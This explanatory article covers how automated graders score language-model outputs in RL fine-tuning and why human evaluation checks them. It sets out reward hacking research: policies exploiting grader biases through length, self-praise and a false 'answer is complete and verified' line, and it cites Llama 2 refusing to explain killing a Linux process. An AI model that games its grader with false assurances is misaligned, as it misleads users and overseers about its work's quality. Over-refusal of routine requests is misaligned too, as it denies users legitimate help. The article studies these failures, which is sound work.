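# Human evaluation as the check on automated graders in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

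## How automated graders are used in training, and where human evaluation comes in

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model first learns to continue text, in a stage called pretraining, and fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and a copy saved during training a *checkpoint*.

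The scores used in training almost always come from an *automated grader*, a program or model that scores outputs without a person. For arithmetic or code, the grader can check exactly whether the answer matches or the tests pass. Medical advice and summaries can't be checked this way, so their score is a *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for the quality the developers want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, notes that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots. A policy can therefore keep gaining proxy reward after its real quality has stopped improving. To catch this, developers run *human evaluation*, in which people judge new outputs and their judgements are kept out of the training signal. When the two measures disagree, the usual advice is to trust the human evaluation.

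### One step of training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, makes the loop easy to follow. One step goes like this:

1. The algorithm draws a prompt from a training set.
2. The policy produces a group of different outputs for that prompt, often 16.
3. The grader gives each output a number.
4. The algorithm compares each number with the rest of the group and works out an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse than its siblings an output did.
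5. The algorithm changes the policy's weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

In the usual form, which *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) sets out, the advantage of output $i$ in a group of $G$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

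Suppose four outputs receive grades of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Grades of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. If the 0.04 gap between the highest and lowest grades came from a quirk of the grader rather than the quality of the work, the policy would learn that quirk as strongly as it would learn a large difference in quality. Some variants of the algorithm drop the division, but they do so because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail.

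Two brakes act on the update. Clipping limits how far a single batch of outputs can push the policy. The second brake, the *KL penalty*, works on the whole run. It compares the policy $\pi$ with a frozen copy of the model from before the run, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts a charge for the difference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

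Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $r$ the proxy reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's outputs. In GRPO, the policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ start out identical (*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, 2026), so the divergence begins at zero. It grows fastest when the policy favours text that the reference model would almost never produce, which is why the penalty helps against the crudest failures, such as endless repetition or a sudden change of language.

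The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized, and the penalty is often small. With $\beta = 0.01$, an output that is a hundred times more likely under the policy than under the reference model adds about 0.05 to the penalty in the formula above, on a scale where grades run from 0 to 1. The penalty also measures only distance from the reference model. The reference model already produces padding and flattery quite readily, so a policy can probably move a long way towards them with little penalty.

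### Three kinds of automated grader

A *reward model* is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number. It learns from human comparisons. People see two outputs for the same prompt and choose one, and training fits the numbers to their choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of a contest between two items with hidden strengths:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

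If the two scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If the first output scores one point higher, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers it, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen output's score above the rejected one's. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a reward of 3.2 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

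Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula was originally used to match players in games, and that it is unclear whether it suits grading text. A chess player meets many opponents, and each result improves the estimate of that player's strength. In a preference dataset, most outputs are compared with very few others, so the reward model has to apply what it learns from these comparisons to outputs that nobody has compared.

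An *LLM judge* needs no such dataset because it is a general language model instructed to grade. Lambert reproduces the best-known example of such an instruction, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It tells the judge to pick the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better", considering accuracy, depth, creativity and a few other qualities. The judge must ignore the order and length of the answers, explain its reasoning briefly, and end with a letter for A, B or a tie. The instruction to ignore length suggests that such judges tend to be swayed by it. A training run usually needs a grade for one output at a time, and the instruction can then be very short. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested a judge that received the question, the answer and little more than a request to rate overall quality from 1 ("very poor") to 10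 ("excellent"). They rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1 and used it directly as the reward.

A *rubric grader* is an LLM judge that checks an output against a written list of weighted criteria. The criteria usually differ from prompt to prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write them from a reference answer, and then a second model decide for each criterion whether an output met it. If $c_j$ is 1 for a criterion met and 0 for one missed, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

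$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight puts a prompt with five criteria on the same scale as a prompt with twenty.

One of their medical prompts describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is too acidic) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is dangerous. Three of the rubric's seven criteria, applied to invented outputs, are enough to show the arithmetic.

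| Criterion | Weight | Output A: computes 780 and gives it all | Output B: gives 150 and explains why, without the formula | Output C: does all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 5/14 = 0.36 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 14/14 = 1.00 |

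The dangerous answer still gets more than a third of the marks. If output C also made a false claim about another drug, its reward would remain 1.00, because no criterion on this short list covers that claim.

Rubrics can include pitfalls, which are criteria that describe something bad and carry a negative weight. *RAR^2* (2026) subtracts a pitfall's absolute weight from the numerator and leaves it out of the denominator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead awards points for avoiding the pitfall and includes its absolute weight in the denominator. If output B fell into a pitfall of weight −1, it would get 8/14 = 0.57 by the first method and 9/15 = 0.60 by the second. The choice makes little difference here, except that the first method can produce a negative reward, while the second always stays between 0 and 1.

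Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of summing scores for each criterion. Policies trained on that rating did best overall, but a single rating makes it harder to tell which criterion affected the grade.

### Why people cannot grade the run itself

Even a modest experiment can require millions of grading verdicts. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, a small policy with 7 billion parameters went through 12,519 prompts five times and produced 16 outputs for each prompt on each pass, or 1,001,520 outputs per run. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts, so at that rate the grader returned about 26 million verdicts per run.

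Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Human grades for this run would cost between one and ten million dollars, compared with less than ten thousand for a model's. Speed may be the harder limit. The run made roughly 480 updates in about a day and a half, so people would have to grade some 2,100 outputs every four or five minutes. They couldn't grade in advance, because the policy produces the outputs for each update only after the previous update has changed it. Difficult professional work would take much longer to grade. Expert judges spent about an hour on each comparison in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, and at that rate a million judgements would take one person 500 working years.

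Evaluation is a far smaller job. Five hundred comparisons at $10 each cost $5,000, and a team can collect them for a few checkpoints after the run or during a pause in training.

### Forms of human evaluation

The most common form of human evaluation is the blind pairwise comparison. A judge sees a prompt and two outputs in random order, without being told which system produced which, and picks the better one. Comparison suits people because it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But as Lambert describes in *Preference Data*, the preferred output is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

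Some comparisons ask evaluators only to choose the better output. Others offer five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or eight, which leaves no middle option for a tie. A *rating scale* asks for a score on a single output, for instance from 1 to 5. Deployed products mostly collect a cruder signal, a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

A *win rate* is the share of pairwise comparisons in which judges prefer the policy's output. A policy that wins 55 of 100 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 35 has a win rate of 60% if ties count as half. The figure means little without the *comparison baseline*, the fixed alternative against which the policy's output is judged. A 60% win rate against last year's model is a very different achievement from 60% against an expert's own work. A policy that already wins 95% of the time has almost no room to show improvement against the same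 baseline.

When evaluators compare many systems with one another, they often convert the results into an Elo-type score, named after the rating system in chess. These scores use the same Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. Here the formula estimates the strength of a whole system from many contests, which is much closer to its original use than its use in reward models is.

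### Three uses of human judgement

The same two-button screen can serve different purposes, depending on what is done with the judgements it collects. Lambert observes that some applications train models on users' choices, while others use them only to compare models.

Human judgements can be used to build a grader. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, whose training became the template for ChatGPT's, on people's comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Rubric graders also draw on people, through the reference answers or the criteria themselves. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on different kinds of rubric and tested them on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Policies trained on rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people and 32.0% for rubrics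 that a model wrote without a reference answer. Human knowledge helped, but the judgements used to build a grader can't also serve as a check on it, because whatever the labellers overlooked or overvalued is now part of the reward.

Developers also use human evaluation to validate a grader before a training run. Experts label a set of outputs, the grader scores the same outputs, and the developer computes the agreement rate or a similar measure. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a product that the company is now withdrawing, recommends a simple version of this check, confirming that the grader ranks three answers in the same order as experts did. Mahmoud and colleagues tested two graders against experts' pass-or-fail labels on some 3,200 pairs of output and criterion in medicine and about as many in science. The cheaper grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science on macro-F1,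 a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1.

The test cannot show whether a gap of four to six points is minor, because the labelled outputs came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, older models that had never trained against either grader. Gunjal and colleagues' validation set has a similar limitation. It pairs 3,027 answers approved by clinicians with copies that a language model had deliberately made worse. A judge that detects these deliberate faults may still miss the ones a policy develops when training rewards them.

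The remaining use of human evaluation is to test the trained policy. After training in which the grader has scored thousands of the policy's outputs, people judge its current outputs against those of a baseline or an earlier checkpoint. This differs from validation, which tests the grader, and a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other. OpenAI's guide treats high scores from the model grader combined with poor scores from human experts as a sign that the policy has learned to exploit its grader.

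Human evaluation in this last sense can serve as a *north-star metric*, a measure the team uses to decide when other measures disagree, and not as a training signal. Suppose the checkpoint after 200 updates has an average grade of 0.62 and wins 58% of blind comparisons against the starting model, while the checkpoint after 450 updates has a grade of 0.74 and wins 51%. A team that treats human evaluation as its north star ships the earlier checkpoint, provided it has enough comparisons to rule out chance. In the classic example of such a disagreement, OpenAI's 2020 study of summarisation, people preferred moderately trained policies to heavily trained ones.

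One reason for ranking the measures this way is Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias", while labels from models are low-noise and high-bias. Noise shrinks as a team collects more judgements, but a grader's bias stays the same however many outputs it scores, and training pushes the policy towards outputs that the bias favours. The rule is rough because people also share biases, such as a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with their own views.

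Keeping human evaluation out of training takes some discipline. If a team adds its evaluation verdicts to the reward model's training data, they no longer provide an independent check on the grader, and the team needs to collect new judgements. Choosing among checkpoints by human win rate also optimizes slightly for that metric. The highest win rate among twenty checkpoints is partly due to luck, so a careful team measures the winner again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

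## Theory: why a grader that agrees with people can still mislead training

A developer who validates a grader against experts learns how often the two agree on one fixed set of outputs. Training then replaces those outputs with new ones, and the agreement may not carry over. Whether it does depends on what the grader's errors are made of, so it helps to split a grade into parts, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do for LLM judges in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*:

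$$\text{grade} = \text{quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Quality is what the developers want. Bias is whatever else the grader consistently rewards, such as length or flattery. Noise is the part of the score that changes when the grader scores the same output again. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when average bias rises during training while average quality stays flat or falls.

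A policy can't learn noise, because no kind of output attracts it reliably. Bias and quality both depend on features of the output, and the training algorithm receives only their sum. Which of them grows faster follows from the form of the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the grade:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

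*CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on visual rewards, uses this formula to predict which outcomes optimisation will amplify. As the penalty $\beta$ shrinks, the average of any property $f$ of the outputs changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the grade:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}(f, r)$$

If quality and bias vary independently, the average of each rises at a rate equal to its variance. Optimisation therefore has the larger effect on whichever varies more among the policy's current outputs. If a model's answers to a prompt are about equal in quality but differ threefold in length, training with a grader that scores longer answers higher will mostly make the answers longer.

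### Choosing the best of a hundred outputs

Suppose that quality and the grader's error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The grade is their sum. For a random pair of outputs, the difference in grade has a correlation of $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with the difference in quality, and the grader picks the better output with probability

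$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho = 75\%.$$

If the grader picks the output it grades highest out of 100, the winner's grade averages 3.55, because the highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51 and the grades have a standard deviation of 1.41. Half of the variance in grades comes from quality, so the winner's quality averages 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error. A perfect grader would pick an output with an average quality of 2.51. With 10,000 outputs to choose from, the winner's average grade rises to 5.45 and its average quality to 2.72.

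The grade shows twice the actual improvement, but quality never falls. If all graders erred this way, a developer could discount the grades and keep training.

Accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well a real reward model will work in training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derived the relationship between accuracy and over-optimisation for normally distributed scores and noise, then tested ten reward models whose training labels they had corrupted to different degrees. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the others as proxies. Accuracy correlated with the resulting policy's performance at 0.75 when the proxy only chose among finished outputs, and at 0.64 when it guided reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

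The normal model is still useful as an upper limit on what a grader can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as a choice among independent normal draws and prove that the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ the KL divergence from the reference model, $M$ the number of human comparisons behind the grader, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of 100 corresponds to a divergence of about 3.6, which gives a limit of 2.69, a little above the 2.51 of the perfect grader. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Once the data are the binding limit, doubling it takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. Moving the policy further from the reference model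 than the data support brings no more guaranteed quality, only more opportunity to exploit errors.

### A rare feature that the grader overvalues

Suppose the outputs are the same, except that 1% of them end with the claim that the answer is complete and verified. This claim raises the grade by 3 but lowers quality by 1, because nobody has verified anything and some readers will stop checking.

Only about 2% of random pairs contain the line ($1 - 0.99^2$), so even a grader that gets all of them wrong lowers its measured agreement rate by at most about 2 points. With the normal distributions above, the rate falls from 75.0% to 74.1%. A validation test on 500 pairs has a margin of error of nearly four points, which is too large to detect that drop.

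Training still makes the line more common. By the formula for the best policy, it appears in 17% of outputs at $\beta = 1$, in 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ and in over 99% at $\beta = 0.3$. Even a small bonus can have a large effect if the penalty is small. With grades between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.01$, a bonus of 0.05 raises the line from 1% of outputs to 60%.

The table follows the line as it spreads, with everything else about the outputs held fixed.

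| Share of outputs with the line | Change in average grade | Change in average quality | Agreement on pairs of the policy's own outputs | Agreement when each pair has one policy output and one starting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (start) | 0 | 0 | 74% | 74% |
| 50% | +1.47 | −0.49 | 53% | 53% |
| 80% | +2.37 | −0.79 | 61% | 40% |
| 100% | +2.97 | −0.99 | 75% | 31% |

Agreement has to be measured on the current policy's outputs, because a test on the starting model's outputs would give 74% at every stage. Once every output from the policy contains the line, it no longer affects comparisons between them, and the grader appears as accurate as before. The fault shows only when outputs with the line are compared with outputs that lack it, which is a reason to compare the policy with a fixed baseline or an earlier checkpoint.

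In a real run, training would also improve the outputs in other ways, so the policy might end up better than it started, though worse than without the line. Training can also reward a feature only after it appears in an output. If 1% of outputs have the feature, about one in seven groups of 16 outputs contains at least one example. A feature found in one output per million might appear once in a whole run.

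Wang and colleagues tested how quickly a policy finds such features. They trained a small model against a judge to which they had added a bonus of 0.5 for one feature, which was either particular words, blessings, self-praise or a certain format. They tried each feature on two tasks, and in six of the eight settings the policy began to exploit the bonus between update 68 and update 478. It found features sooner when they already tended to occur in good answers. In the other two settings it never found the feature, probably because the feature was so rare in those tasks. On HealthBench, the medical test, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

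Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a related result for a simplified policy with a single prompt. Wrong grades barely affect training if they fall only on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. But the probability threshold for "almost never" shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the result is much less reassuring for long training runs.

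### Measuring agreement on the right outputs

The difference between old and new outputs can be large enough to change which grader is more accurate. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of outputs, treating a stronger reward model's preferences as correct. A model trained only on a public dataset of other models' outputs ranked 76% of pairs correctly on that dataset, but only 59% on outputs from the policy it was going to train. A model trained only on the policy's own outputs ranked 63% correctly on the public dataset and 66% on the policy's outputs, so a developer who compared the two on the public dataset would have chosen the one that was less accurate on the policy's outputs.

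Collecting more comparisons of the original outputs doesn't solve this. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly learns the approximation that best fits the outputs in its training data, but a different approximation may fit later outputs better. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the original outputs.

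Wen and colleagues tested reward models on outputs from the model they were about to optimise, and this did not consistently improve predictions of the final result. The rank correlation with that result fell from 0.75 to 0.64 when the reward model was used to choose among finished outputs, and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 when it was used for reinforcement learning. But these outputs came from the model before training, when a feature like the false assurance is still rare, so the experiment provides little evidence against testing reward models on outputs from a policy that has already changed.

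Fresh outputs can mislead in a different way, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. Suppose that a maths answer must be both correct and in the right format, and that one grader checks only the format. A team tests this grader by asking how often a fully successful output scores higher than a failed one, counting ties as half. If $q$ is the share of failed outputs that already have the right format, the result is

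$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the grader's result against outputs with a bad format, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ its result against well-formatted wrong answers. A format checker can do no better than chance on the latter, unless it has picked up something besides format. On a set of school maths problems, training raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, and by this formula the score of a flawless format checker would fall from 0.92 to 0.52. The team would think that the grader had broken, when in fact the policy had learned to format its answers. Retraining the grader on the fresh outputs could then do real damage, since they contain almost no examples of bad format. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each grader on the requirement it is meant to check, and keeping a stock of outputs that fail it.

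A grader does not always get worse as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a small model through 100 training steps on questions with known answers and checked all 25,600 of its outputs against the answer key. The grader's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But the run was short, and in four of the six cases where Wang and colleagues' policy exploited its judge, the exploitation began only after more than 100 updates.

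### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, and *unhackable* if no change does.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because a plan that scores higher than another is never worse for the owner.

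This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, while the owner values them at 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all small adjustments of probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives all of them the same score. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help. A language model samples its words from probabilities that training can adjust finely, so any grader that disagrees with people about which policy is better is hackable in this sense.

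Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts policies that training might never reach, so a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They conclude that developers should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validate the policy before deployment. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers worry about. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy gives a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. The grader with independent normal errors is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition but not under this one, because choosing by its grades always improves on the starting model. Only a training run can show whether a particular grader pushes a policy below its starting point.

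### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy where the grader is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely at this if the grader's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

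Suppose that the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. The starting model then makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that makes such errors in 1% of outputs raises its average grade by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the starting model. If it instead makes errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of outputs, its average grade rises by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.002. A policy that makes even larger, rarer errors can reach any average grade with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so its quality is no better than the starting model's. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.002 would allow the average error to rise by less than 0.1.

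Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. The best-of-100 example is one such case.

Even a grader that is right on average at every level of quality can mislead training if its errors are not independent of quality. For example, a grader might score very good and very bad outputs perfectly but make large errors, up as often as down, on middling ones. The highest grades would then go mostly to middling outputs that were graded too high, and selecting for still higher grades would not improve quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues, in experiments at OpenAI, saw quality fall under heavy optimisation.

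Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores on ordinary model-written text looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but a policy that used their best find 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.03 in reward for a divergence of 13. This is decent evidence against heavy tails, though a better search might find text with more extreme scores, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. A rubric grader with scores between 0 and 1 can't make enormous errors, but it can still overvalue a false assurance by a modest amount, which was enough in the example above.

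### Errors among the best outputs

An agreement rate counts every mistake equally, but training depends most on the outputs with the highest grades. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this precise for a grader that puts outputs in the wrong order. They measure quality as an output's rank among the starting model's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let $f$ map this true rank to the rank the grader gives it. The win rate of the best policy against the starting model is then

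$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true rank of the output that the grader places at $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight that the policy gives to that output. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so different graders can be compared at the same distance from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.2$, the output that the grader puts at the top gets 148 times the weight of the one at the bottom.

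The formula gives very different results for two graders with the same agreement rate if one reverses the order of the better half of outputs and the other reverses the order of the worse half. Both rank everything else correctly.

| | Perfect grader | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on random pairs | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Win rate at $\beta = 0.2$ | 81% | 63% | 79% |
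| Win rate at $\beta = 0.05$ | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Win rate as $\beta$ approaches 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Training against a grader that misranks good outputs among themselves first improves the policy and then undoes the improvement, while misranking bad outputs among themselves does almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking just the top 10% of outputs correctly is enough to approach the best possible win rate at a moderate KL divergence.

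A validation set should therefore contain many pairs in which both outputs are good. Such pairs are harder to collect, because the starting model seldom produces excellent work and people have more trouble with close comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the grade depends on quality alone, so it leaves out features like the false assurance, which can give equally good outputs different grades. How a given grader's mistakes are spread between good and bad outputs is an empirical question.

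### Accurate grades that barely vary

A grader can also fail by teaching too slowly. Agreement depends only on which output gets the higher grade, while the size of the update depends on how far apart the grades are. Razin and colleagues call the spread of grades over a policy's likely outputs the *reward variance*. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

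$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the grade. In a simpler setting, where training can adjust the probability of each output separately, they prove that a grader that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. It is enough for the inaccurate grader to give a very high score to one good output.

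They tested the idea on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a stronger reward model to supply the true reward. One of their graders kept the true ranking but squeezed the grades together. It improved the policy much more slowly than graders that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. Across all the graders, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed grader, which they had built to make the point. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because with inaccurate graders the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

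The theorems assume exact gradients, and the main experiments used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division would cancel a uniform shrinking of reward differences. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a grader that works well for training one model may produce little learning in another. A flat win rate in human evaluation may therefore mean that the policy is exploiting its grader, or that the grader's rewards vary too little for the policy to learn much. If the grader's scores are flat too, low variance is the more likely explanation.

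Some grading errors even help training. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs when these are more likely than excellent ones. A grader that grades the mediocre outputs too low can then speed up learning. Shang and colleagues also designed accuracy measures that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

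### Objective mismatch

These results all concern a gap between measures that developers tend to treat as the same. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this *objective mismatch*. A reward model learns to predict people's choices on a fixed dataset, the policy learns to maximise the reward model's score, and developers then test the finished model with evaluations that played no part in either step. Success at one stage does not mathematically guarantee success at the next. Lambert and Calandra trace the problem to three assumptions: that a model is improving as long as its reward rises, that the available evaluations cover what users will do, and that a reward model that predicts preferences well is also a good training target.

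One example is Llama 2, a chat model from Meta that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. The model had apparently learned to be cautious about the word. This error would barely affect an agreement rate measured on a dataset with few such questions.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no experiments, so it can't show how often the mismatch matters or how large it is. Lambert and Calandra think that the link between the reward model and the policy is the easiest to improve by engineering, and that the problem is easiest to see in the link between training and evaluation. They call for measuring how closely evaluation results follow the reward during training.

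## Experiments in which a stronger model stands in for people

To find out whether a policy's real quality peaks and then falls during training against a particular grader, researchers have to measure that quality many times during the run. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a *stand-in judge*, a stronger model or a panel of models whose score they treat as the truth.

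The researchers train the policy as usual and save checkpoints at regular intervals. They have each checkpoint answer a fixed set of test prompts, then score the answers with both the training grader and the stand-in, whose score never enters the reward. If both scores rise, the policy is learning something that the stand-in also scores highly. If the stand-in's score falls while the training grader's keeps rising, the policy has over-optimised, at least by the stand-in's standard.

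In some experiments, the stand-in also supplies the labels used to build the grader. The stand-in's judgments are then correct by definition, so the experiment tests only how well the grader keeps matching them when a policy trains against it. In other experiments, the researchers compare an existing, inexpensive grader with a model they have reason to think is better. This is closer to what developers do, but the results are only as reliable as the stand-in's judgments.

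### The first curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their stand-in for people was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one that model scores highest.

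Both methods gave curves that rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ for the gain in the stand-in's score, they found that these formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains erode as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both depend on the method and the grader. Gao and colleagues connect $\alpha$ with ordinary noise, which makes quality rise more slowly than the grade. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to outputs unlike anything in the grader's training data. For example, a grader may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary noise never lowered quality in the best-of-100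 example, so the downturn is evidence of another kind of error.

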